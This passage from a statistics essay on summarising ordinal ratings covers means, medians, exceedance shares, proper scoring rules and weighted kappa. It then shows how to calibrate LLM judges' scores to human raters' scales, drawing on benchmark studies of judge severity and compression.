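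where $\mathbf 1\{c\ge k\}$ is 1 if the report is at or above the rating and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is any function that never decreases. With $\alpha=0.5$ this is half the distance between $g(c)$ and $g(k)$. Since $g$ can be any recoding, absolute error leads to the median whatever increasing numbers we attach to the ratings. Squared error leads to a different report for each coding.

But the median often gives different answers the same score, and all three of our example answers get a 3. When Wang and colleagues had LLM judges score answers from 1 to 9, the medians tied in 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama-3.1-8B. The mean was higher for the better answer in about 70% of those tied pairs, so the median was discarding useful information. On a scale from 1 to 99, the ties fell to 9% and 11%.

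The median can also jump when opinion is split. If 51 of 100 raters give a 1 and the other 49 give a 5, the median is 1. If two raters switch from 1 to 5, the median becomes 5, while the mean only moves from 2.96 to 3.04.

Like the median, lower percentiles are unaffected by recoding, but they are more sensitive to bad ratings. The 25th percentile is the highest rating that more than three quarters of the raters gave or exceeded. It is 3 for A and C but 1 for B. Wang and colleagues tried the 1st percentile, which gives an answer a low score if the judge assigns even a 1% probability to a low rating. It was more accurate than the median in three of four comparisons on the nine-point scale.

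### The share at or above a rating

The share of ratings at 4 or above is easy to explain and supports claims about ratios. For example, more than twice as many raters were pleased with B as with A, however the ratings are spaced.

But someone has to choose the cut-off and, as with the earlier pass marks, moving it from 4 to 3 changes the order from B, C, A to C, A, B. The share at 4 or above is the same as the mean after recoding the five ratings as 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. This puts all of the distance between 3 and 4, which is the most unequal spacing possible on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. A harmful answer therefore counts the same as an adequate one, which makes the share a poor general measure of quality. It is reasonable if the team will publish every answer rated 4 or above and discard the rest, since that decision has only two outcomes.

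Comparing shares also requires large panels. With twenty raters per answer, B leads C by one rater at this cut-off, or 5 percentage points. For a lead of that size to be twice its standard error, each answer would need about 780 raters.

Reporting a second share often helps more than refining the first. B has 45% of its ratings at 4 or above and 30% at 1, while C has 40% at 4 or above and none at 1. With both shares, readers can see the trade-off and judge it for themselves.

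### Stated values

A team that needs one number can choose a value for each rating and average those values. The result still depends on the spacing between the values, but that spacing is now an explicit choice that others can read and dispute.

The table uses −10 for "harmful", 0 for "useless", 2 for "adequate", 3 for "good" and 4 for "excellent". One way to check such values is to turn them into exchange rates. With these values, two and a half excellent answers make up for one harmful answer. If the people who will use the scores find that absurd, the values are wrong. Another useful check is whether the ranking depends on the exact penalty. If the value of "harmful" is $-h$, B's average is $2.15-0.30h$, which is below A's 2.00 for any $h$ above 0.5. B therefore comes last whether the team sets the penalty at 2 or 20.

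Few researchers choose their own values. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2025) describes a review of 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals, in which only one paper used custom values for an ordered scale. In that paper, Serge Sharoff asked raters how far a text fitted a description such as "informative report", and coded the answers as 0 for "none or hardly at all", 0.5 for "slightly", 1 for "somewhat or partly" and 2 for "strongly or very much so".

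Sönning compared these values with three studies in which people placed such words on an evenly divided scale. On average, they put "slightly" at 2.4 out of 10, "somewhat" and "partly" at 3.5, and "very much" at 8.7. Rescaled to run from 0 to 2, the four response options are at about 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 2. Sharoff was therefore right to widen the top gap and could have widened it further. How much worse a harmful answer is than a useless one depends on what happens to the people who receive it, which studies of how people read the words can't measure.

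Wang and colleagues tested another way to penalise bad ratings, which they call the risk-averse mean. It subtracts from the mean a measure of how far ratings fall below it:

$$\mu-\sqrt{\sum_{k<\mu}p_k(\mu-k)^2}.$$

A score that penalizes disagreement gives C 2.98, A 2.74 and B 1.96. On RewardBench, this score was more accurate than the plain mean by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the ordinary rating numbers, so it assumes equal spacing as much as the mean does, and nobody has stated the penalty in terms of outcomes. Assigning a value directly to each rating is easier to defend.

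### The probability that one answer outrates another

The *probability of superiority* extends our earlier comparison of A and B. It is the probability that a random rating from one distribution is higher than a random rating from another, counting a tie as half a win. It is 0.62 for C over A, 0.54 for B over A, and 0.52 for C over B. This puts C first, then B, then A, as the mean does, and no recoding that keeps the ratings in order can change the result.

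With other distributions, the comparisons can form the kind of cycle mentioned earlier. Suppose answer P always gets a 3. Answer Q gets a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. Answer R gets a 1 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6.

- P beats Q whenever Q gets a 2, which has probability 0.60.
- Q beats R whenever Q gets a 5, and also when Q gets a 2 and R gets a 1. The probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.
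- R beats P whenever R gets a 4, which has probability 0.60.

Each answer beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so there is no best answer. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the discovery of such cycles to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. The cycles became widely known in 1970, when Martin Gardner's magazine column described four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. Each die beats the next in the cycle with probability 2/3.

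*On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives the highest probability that every win in a cycle can reach at once. It is 0.618 for three items and 2/3 for four, and it approaches 3/4 as the number of items grows. P, Q and R are therefore close to the worst case for three items. A cycle of any length includes at least one win with a probability below 3/4, so a ranking contains no cycle if every answer beats all those below it with a probability above 3/4.

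The standard remedy is to compare every answer with the same reference. *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2016) uses the average of all the distributions, weighted equally, as that reference. An older method weights them by sample size, so the result depends on how many observations each group has. In the paper's example with three bell curves, the best group scores 0.635 or 0.815 under the older method, depending only on the group sizes. With equal weights, it scores 0.727 both times.

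For P, Q and R, the chances of outrating a random rating from the pool are 0.500, 0.513 and 0.487, which puts Q first. But the result depends on which answers are in the pool. Removing R gives P a score of 0.55 and Q a score of 0.45, so P moves ahead of Q even though neither's ratings have changed. When a cycle is perfectly balanced, this method produces a tie. *Success-Odds* (2020) gives an example of three dice where each beats the next in a circle with probability 0.57, and all three do equally well against a mixture of them.

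Comparing answers with a pool also brings back the spacing. The score of an answer is the average, over its ratings, of the chance that each rating beats one from the pool. These chances act as a recoding. For A, B and C they are:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the pool | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The gap between 3 and 4 is four times the gap between 1 and 2 only because 3s and 4s are common in the pool while 1s and 2s are rare. If a rating of 1 means "harmful", the method gives the least weight to the distinction that may matter most. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* warns about this kind of hidden trade-off in methods based on order.

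### The log score

Measuring how well a judge predicts human ratings doesn't require summarising its distribution. A *scoring rule* compares the whole predicted distribution with the rating that a person gives. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. Scoring rules measure the quality of forecasts, so they don't measure whether an answer is good.

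The *log score* is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the rating that occurred, and lower is better. If B's shares are the forecast and the rating is 5, the score is $-\log 0.4=0.92$. The other four probabilities don't affect the score, so it uses neither the order of the ratings nor the distances between them. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the manual for the scoringrules software package, notes that the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

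One cost is that near misses earn nothing, as with the cross-entropy loss used to train judges.

The other drawback is an infinite penalty for any rating with zero probability in the forecast. If A's shares are the forecast, a single rating of 5 makes the penalty infinite. Adding half a rating at each point, the correction suggested earlier for resampling, avoids this. With twenty raters, the probability of a 5 becomes 0.5/22.5 = 0.022, and the penalty becomes 3.8.

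### The ranked probability score

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced the *ranked probability score* in 1969, and weather forecasters have used it widely since, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014). A five-point scale has four cut points between neighbouring ratings. At each one, the forecast implies a probability that the rating will be on the lower side. Call these cumulative probabilities $F_1$ to $F_4$. The score adds up their squared errors:

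$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big(F_j-\mathbf 1\{k\le j\}\big)^2 .$$

A's cumulative probabilities are 0, 0.10, 0.80 and 1. If the rating is 1, it is below every cut point, so the score is 1² + 0.90² + 0.20² + 0² = 1.85. If the rating is 5, it is above every cut point, so the score is 0² + 0.10² + 0.80² + 1² = 1.65. A rating of 3 gives a score of 0.05. Some papers, including Galdran's *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023), divide the score by the number of cut points so that it runs from 0 to 1.

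The true distribution is the best forecast. At each cut point, the score is the squared error of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and the best prediction under squared error is that outcome's mean, which is the true cumulative share.

Statisticians often recommend this score for ordinal data. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes it as tailored to outcomes that people can rank but whose differences they can't quantify. Yet *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) points out that its penalty rises linearly with distance, "implying that node categorizations are an interval scale". If a forecast puts all its probability on one rating, the penalty is the number of cut points between that rating and the actual one. Forecasting a 1 when the rating is 3 therefore gets a penalty of 2, the same as forecasting a 3 when the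 rating is 5.

Both descriptions are partly right, and a weighted version of the score shows how:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}g_j\big(F_j-\mathbf 1\{k\le j\}\big)^2 .$$

The penalty for a certain but wrong forecast is now the sum of the weights between the forecast rating and the actual one, so the weights set the distances between adjacent ratings. The scoringrules manual gives a corresponding result for continuous outcomes, where weighting the cut points is equivalent to transforming the outcomes and then using the ordinary score. Setting every weight to 1 therefore assumes equal spacing. The true distribution is still the best forecast under any positive weights, so the score is valid for ordinal data. But real forecasts are imperfect, and which of two imperfect forecasts scores better can depend on the weights.

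Suppose two judges predict the ratings of B. Judge X gets everything right except that it predicts 10% of ratings at 1 and 25% at 2, when the true shares are 30% and 5%. Judge Y errs only at the top, predicting 30% at 4 and 15% at 5 when the true shares are 5% and 40%. Each judge is wrong at a single cut point, by 0.20 for X and 0.25 for Y. Their expected scores exceed the best possible by

$$0.04\,g_1\ \text{for X}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0625\,g_4\ \text{for Y}.$$

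With equal weights, X is better. If the bottom gap is twice the top one, Y is better, because X missed two thirds of the harmful ratings. X also has the better log score (0.25 above the best possible, against 0.30 for Y), and would have it whichever ratings the judges had confused.

Galdran criticises the ranked probability score for favouring symmetric forecasts. On a three-point scale where the true rating is the middle one, it penalises a forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 less than one of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, although the second gives the correct rating more probability. Galdran's alternative, which averages the absolute errors at the cut points and squares the result, reverses this ranking. But the new score is not proper, which is a worse problem. If the true shares are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, forecasting them exactly has an expected penalty of 0.186, while putting all the probability on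 the middle rating has one of 0.150, so a judge trained on this score would learn to understate disagreement.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Many benchmarks compare single ratings using *quadratic weighted kappa*. *DSBench* (2024), a test of AI systems on data science tasks, includes an essay-scoring competition that uses it. The measure runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and can be negative:

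$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}} .$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human rated $i$ and the judge rated $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the numerator is the average squared difference between the rating numbers. Kappa therefore relies on the same assumption about the distances between ratings as squared error.

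Quadratic weighted kappa still assumes that the ratings are equally spaced, because its denominator only changes the scale of the result. Suppose a human gives each of the five ratings to 20 answers. Judge X agrees except that it rates ten of the 1s as 2, and Judge Y agrees except that it rates ten of the 5s as 4. Both have a kappa of 0.973. If we recode 1 as 0, which doubles the gap between the lowest two ratings, X falls to 0.923 and Y rises to 0.982.

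In 1969, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt defined weighted kappa with a separate weight for each pair of ratings, so a team could state how serious each confusion is and didn't have to use squared distances. Warrens describes the weights as generally arbitrary, but notes an argument for quadratic ones. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic weights make kappa an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of how consistently raters distinguish between items. That correlation is computed from the rating numbers, so the result explains why quadratic weights are popular but doesn't justify the spacing. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) repeats a criticism that quadratic weights distort the distances between categories. Linear weights, the usual alternative, replace $(i-j)^2$ with $|i-j|$ but still treat all steps as equal.

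The same assumption affects some of the evidence for the ranked probability score. Galdran tested scoring rules on two sets of medical images by discarding the predictions that scored worst under each rule and checking how much the quadratic weighted kappa of the rest improved. The ranked probability score did better than the log score on both sets. But this kappa penalizes large numerical misses more than small ones, so the test favored a rule that also counts distance.

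### Choosing a summary

Five signs suggest that the mean is unsuitable, and two of them are visible in the rating distribution. The first is two peaks, as in B's distribution, because the mean then describes an opinion that few raters hold. The second is ratings piled up at one end of the scale. In that case the mean understates real differences, as explained earlier, and no other summary of the same ratings can recover them.

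The other three signs come from how people will use the score. One is a label such as "unsafe", which means an answer is unusable rather than just worse. Another is a claim about ratios, such as "this change helped twice as much as that one".

The last is a reward under which good ratings can outweigh rare bad ones. Suppose one model's answers are always good, and another's are excellent 95% of the time and harmful 5% of the time. With the stated values used above, the first scores 3.0 and the second 3.3. The penalty for harm would have to exceed 16 for the first model to score higher. If only 1% of the second model's answers were harmful and the rest were excellent, the penalty would have to exceed 96. As in the earlier example of offensive text, a separate limit on the share of harmful ratings is safer than any fixed penalty.

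| Use | Sign that the mean is unsuitable | What to report or use |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average of new ratings | None | Mean |
| Describe one answer | Two peaks | All five shares, or the shares at both ends |
| Rank answers | A plausible recoding reverses the order | Mean of stated values |
| Compare very good or very bad answers | Ratings piled up at one end | Share at the end rating, then new ratings on a longer scale |
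| Accept or reject answers | A label marks a break in kind | Share at or above the pass mark, with a limit on the share at that label |
| Say how much better one answer is | The claim is a ratio of differences | Difference in a named share, or the range of ratios under plausible spacings |
| Reward a model in training | Good ratings can buy off rare bad ones | Mean of stated values, with a limit on the share of the worst rating |
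| Test a judge's predicted distribution | Different distributions share a mean | Log score, or ranked probability score with stated weights |

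## Checking that a model's scores sit on the raters' scale

When an LLM judge supplies the ratings, its 3 may not mean the same as a person's 3, even if it ranks the answers correctly. Suppose a judge reports means of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.45 for A, B and C. It ranks them in the same order as the raters do, but all three fall below the pass mark of 3 that they clear on the raters' own means.

### The same order at a different level

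*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) describes a hypothetical worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every measure based on order gives the judge a perfect score, even though the judge rates all five summaries below 7 and the worker would use three of them without edits.

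The judge's scores here are all four points too low. Stretching the scale also leaves the order alone: ratings of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would rank the summaries correctly and pass two of them. In general, if $x_{ti}$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ to task $t$, replacing it with

$$x'_{ti}=a_t\,x_{ti}+b_t,\qquad a_t>0,$$

changes no comparison between two answers to the same task.

Since $b_t$ can differ from task to task, a judge can order the answers within every task correctly and still put the tasks in the wrong order. Suppose workers give 5 and 6 to two answers to one task, and 7 and 8 to two answers to another. If the judge gives 7 and 8 to the first pair and 5 and 6 to the second, it ranks the answers within each pair correctly but reverses the order of the task means. Lyu and Thompson counted more than 7,000 such reversals in real data.

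### An audit against workers' ratings

The data come from a survey in which American workers rated AI answers to tasks from occupations they had experience in. Lyu and Thompson used its 45,796 ratings to build O\*NET-Bench, a test for judges. The test is named after O\*NET, the US database of occupations that supplied the tasks. On the survey's scale, 1 means the answer needs complete rework, 7 means just good enough to use without edits, and 9 means superior. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings, on 4,501 ratings held back for testing.

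Most configurations ordered answers moderately well. Pair accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a judge orders as the workers did, with half credit for ties, so guessing scores 0.50. Twenty-five of the 33 configurations reached at least 0.60, and the best reached 0.658. But a simple regression on the words in each answer, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 0.643, so this much agreement doesn't require a language model.

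The judges disagreed far more about how many answers were acceptable. Workers gave 61.1% of the answers a 7 or above, while the judges' shares ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean score minus workers' mean | Share at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, several answers together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
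| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Regression on words | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

The first two judges order answers equally well, but their average scores differ by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. On average, 29 of the 33 configurations gave lower scores than the workers did.

GPT-OSS-120B's mean score is close to the workers' mean, but the share of answers it rates acceptable is 17.3 percentage points higher than theirs. Its scores are less spread out than the workers', and the workers' mean of 6.97 is very close to the pass mark. When a judge's scores cluster near the pass mark, a small upward bias can raise many answers above it. In an extreme case, workers give half the answers a 5 and half a 9, and the judge gives every answer a 7. The means match, but the judge passes twice as many answers as the workers do.

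The fine-tuned Qwen judge may show what happens when a judge prints its most likely rating. The ratings in its training data averaged 6.92, and the most common one was 9. When the judge scored one answer at a time, it gave 89.8% of the answers an 8 or a 9 and never gave a 7. Lyu and Thompson say this is consistent with reporting the mode but don't treat it as proof. Using the digit probabilities to compute a mean rating, as described earlier, is an obvious thing to try.

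To compare criteria for choosing a judge, Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked a configuration on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Picking by pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the acceptable share. Picking by the acceptable share itself cut the error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Picking by mean bias always selected GPT-OSS-120B, with an error of 17.3 points.

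Only one worker rated each answer, so nobody can tell whether the worker or the judge was wrong about a particular answer. But random errors by workers would largely cancel in the averages, so they can't explain a bias of three points.

### Severity and compression in essay scores

Essay scoring shows the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. The statistical models described earlier estimate this kind of difference, called severity, for human raters.

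Trained raters differ much less than the judges do. In a second collection, of English essays with two trained raters each, the two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the 11 judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. That comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the most extreme judges against a single pair of people, but even by standard deviation the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much.

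The direction of the error depends on the task. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that when models judged whether a passage was relevant to a search, they rated too high much more often than too low. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that models from the same provider could differ widely in severity when rating hate speech. The form of the rubric also affects severity. When Sunkavalli's judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity moved by more than three quarters of a human standard deviation.

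A new version of a model can also shift its scores. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted them, and the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A school that made that switch between two year groups would see scores fall steeply even if both groups wrote equally well. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions reliably detected four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

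A judge's severity often varies along the scale. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Their scores were about 88 points too low overall, so adding 88 to every score would leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low.

Some of this apparent compression is regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human scores include some that got a generous rater, so any second rating will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli tested for this on the English essays by using the first rater's scores to sort them and comparing the judges' scores with the second rater's. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, vanished on one and reversed on the other.

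*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly compares judges with people. When the human rating of an essay rose by one point, the judges' ratings rose by 0.29 to 0.44 points on average, against a human benchmark of 0.50. A slope below 1 is normal because raters disagree with one another, but the judges' slopes were also below the human benchmark.

### Changing only the numbers on offer

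Converting existing ratings from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale changes no comparison of means, as shown earlier, but asking a judge to rate on a different scale can change its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on 13 numerical ranges, using the same criteria, and converted all the results to a 0 to 100 scale. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores on the other ranges differed from those on the 0 to 5 range by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

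Some of the ranges were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. But even changing the range from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 9.6% of the scores by more than 10 points, which is more than rounding to the nearest whole number could cause. Tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, were more sensitive than tasks with checkable answers (19.9% against 11.8% over all the ranges).

This seems to happen because the judge overuses certain numbers. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers exactly 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0 to 5 range, it gave 78.9% of the answers the top mark. Kim and colleagues then told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. This reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points. The share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

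Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges, using science and maths questions. For Qwen3.7-Plus, 5.3% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The safest choice is to give the judge the same scale that the human raters used, with the same description of each point.

### Fitting and testing a calibration map

A *calibration map* converts a judge's score into an estimate on the human scale. The procedure is as follows:

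1. Decide whose ratings count, and have those people rate a random sample of the items that the judge will score.
2. Set aside about a third of the sample.
3. On the rest, compare the judge's mean, standard deviation and full distribution of scores with the raters'.
4. Fit the map on those same items.
5. Apply it to the items set aside, and repeat the comparison there.
6. Fit it again whenever the model version, prompt, range of scores or type of item changes.

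The result can depend on which raters are used. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Both panels' averages were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

The simplest map adds a constant to every score. A straight-line map also stretches or shrinks the scale. *Isotonic regression* chooses, among all maps that never decrease, the one with the smallest squared error. *Quantile matching* converts a score at a given percentile of the judge's distribution into the rating at the same percentile of the human distribution:

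$$g(j)=F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big),$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ finds the human rating at that percentile. In the paralegal example, it turns 1 into 5, 2 into 6, and so on.

None of these maps can reverse the order of two items, provided the straight line slopes upwards, so calibration can't correct a judge's bad ranking. When Subasic and colleagues tested 17 calibration methods, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

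Which map is best depends on what the scores are for. A map fitted by squared error predicts average ratings, which, as noted earlier, vary less than single ratings. Quantile matching restores the spread but predicts individual ratings less well. If $r$ is the correlation between judge and human and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{best straight line: }(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2,\qquad \text{line that matches mean and spread: }2(1-r)\,\sigma^2 .$$

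Giving every item the average human rating, which ignores the judge, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings, the best-fitting line reduces the error to $0.75\sigma^2$, but rescaling the scores to match the spread of the human ratings leaves it at $\sigma^2$. Below 0.5, this rescaling is worse than ignoring the judge.

Sunkavalli's results fit these formulas closely. With 100 human-scored essays for fitting, the typical errors (root mean squared) on new essays were:

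| Map | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add a constant | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |

Sunkavalli attributes the last figure to overfitting. But with the judges' average correlation of about 0.515 and a human standard deviation of about 180 points, the formulas give an error of 154 points for the best line and 177 for a map that restores the spread, as quantile matching does. More essays would therefore not have helped quantile matching much.

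Estimating the share of scores at or above a pass mark requires a separate calibration map. Isotonic regression reduced the mean bias of Lyu and Thompson's judges to 0.003 points or less, but the share of calibrated scores at 7 or above still differed from the workers' share by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Predicted averages cluster in the middle, so too few or too many of them reach 7. Fitting the map to the yes-or-no outcome "7 or above" and averaging the predicted probabilities cut the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

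The same method can calibrate every exceedance share. On a 1 to 5 scale, this takes four maps, one for each share from "2 or above" to "5". As shown earlier, these shares are enough to calculate the mean under any coding, and they give the result for any pass mark. The calibrated share at a higher point must never exceed the share at a lower one, so the maps need to be checked for this.

A judge can pass the right share of essays and still get many individual decisions wrong. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest cheap judge in Sunkavalli's study failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Adding a constant to the judge's scores reduced this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that should have failed, so more than a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

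A modest number of human-rated items can be enough. Sunkavalli's error after adding a constant was 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) matched the mean and standard deviation of judges' scores for recorded conversations to those of human ratings. Using eight randomly chosen conversations hardly improved the fit to the human distribution, and they recommend 32 chosen to be representative. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, stopping after 200 rated items gave errors 5% to 6% above each method's lowest.

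The uniformity of the task mattered more than the amount of data. None of the methods Subasic and colleagues tried worked well on BiGGen Bench, where the criteria change from item to item. They recommend a separate map from the model's scores to the raters' scale for each criterion.

A map may also fail on new kinds of items, and a test that compares only score distributions can miss it. Züfle and colleagues fitted maps on conversations between strangers and applied them to calls in which a person booked or changed a flight, mostly with an AI agent. The average distance between different judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29, which shows that the judges now agree with one another about the general level but doesn't show that they agree with people. When judges had to pick which of two calls had handled the task better, none did better than always picking the shorter call, which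 was right 65% of the time. People agreed with one another 84% of the time. A matching distribution is never enough by itself, because even random scores would have the right distribution after quantile matching.

### Matching the distribution for each item

The maps so far match distributions over a whole set of items. Some uses, such as finding the answers people disagree about, require the judge's rating distribution for each item to match the panel's.

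Lyu and colleagues bring a judge's ratings closer to the human distributions by changing its internal calculations. Their method leaves the model's parameters fixed and, at one layer, adds a small learned correction that depends on the text being rated. For ordered ratings, they train the correction on individual raters' scores with the ranked probability score. For their main judge, the average distance from the human distributions fell from 0.565 to 0.352, compared with 0.377 for the best method that transformed only the judge's output.

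On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the average rank correlation between the judge's means and the human means also rose, from 0.449 to 0.579. Calibration maps can't produce this improvement, because they give all items with the same score the same new score.

A distance of 0.352 still looks large, but small panels account for some of it. Even a judge that reproduced B's shares exactly would be 0.35 away from a panel of three raters who gave 1, 5 and 5.

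*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes retraining the model instead. A retraining method that Lyu and colleagues tested for comparison did slightly better than their own, at 0.338, but adjusted about 88 times as many parameters. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't allow. Without that access, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers a statistical model that converts a judge's ratings into probabilities for the human ratings.

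The internal correction also needs human ratings for each criterion. In early tests it transferred poorly between benchmarks, and it made some accurate predictions worse.

### What to report

Lyu and Thompson end with a reporting standard for studies that average judges' scores. The list below combines it with this section's other findings. All the figures should come from items that were not used to choose the judge or fit the map.

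| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | Who the raters were, how many rated each item, and how well they agreed |
| Order | Pair accuracy with half credit for ties, and the share of pairs the judge didn't tie |
| Level | Difference in means with a margin of error, ratio of standard deviations, and both full distributions |
| Pass share | Judge's and raters' shares at the pass mark and at the marks on either side |
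| Size of differences | Gap between two systems according to the judge and according to the raters |
| Baselines | The same figures for a constant score and for a simple text regression |

The share of untied pairs matters because a judge that ties most pairs can still look accurate on the rest. Llama-3.3-70B gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had scored differently. It ordered about 63% of those correctly, but its accuracy over all pairs was 0.507, close to chance.

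A judge and a human rater can also rank outputs similarly but disagree about how much better one system is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater compared raw computer-generated code with a cleaned-up version. Their rankings correlated at 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show whose gap was closer to the truth. A claim about the size of an improvement, or a training reward based on that size, would depend on which gap was right.

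### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration reliably removes mean bias, but it can't add information that the judge's scores lack. After calibration, the best of Lyu and Thompson's judges explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Its typical error was 1.85 points, barely below the ratings' standard deviation of 1.94. Giving every answer the average rating would also have got the mean right. A single worker's rating is noisy, so even a perfect judge would explain well under 100% of the variance, but one rating per answer isn't enough to estimate how far under.

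Running the judge more often doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no closer to the human scores. The human ratings need to be stable too, because no correction of the scale can work if they keep changing, as *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Calibration also preserves the human scale's spacing. Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, recoding the lowest rating as 0 would reverse the order of A and B. If the judge reports only means, a team that adopts the new coding has to recode the human ratings and refit the calibration map. If the judge reports calibrated exceedance shares, the team can apply the new values directly, but it still has to decide what those values should be.
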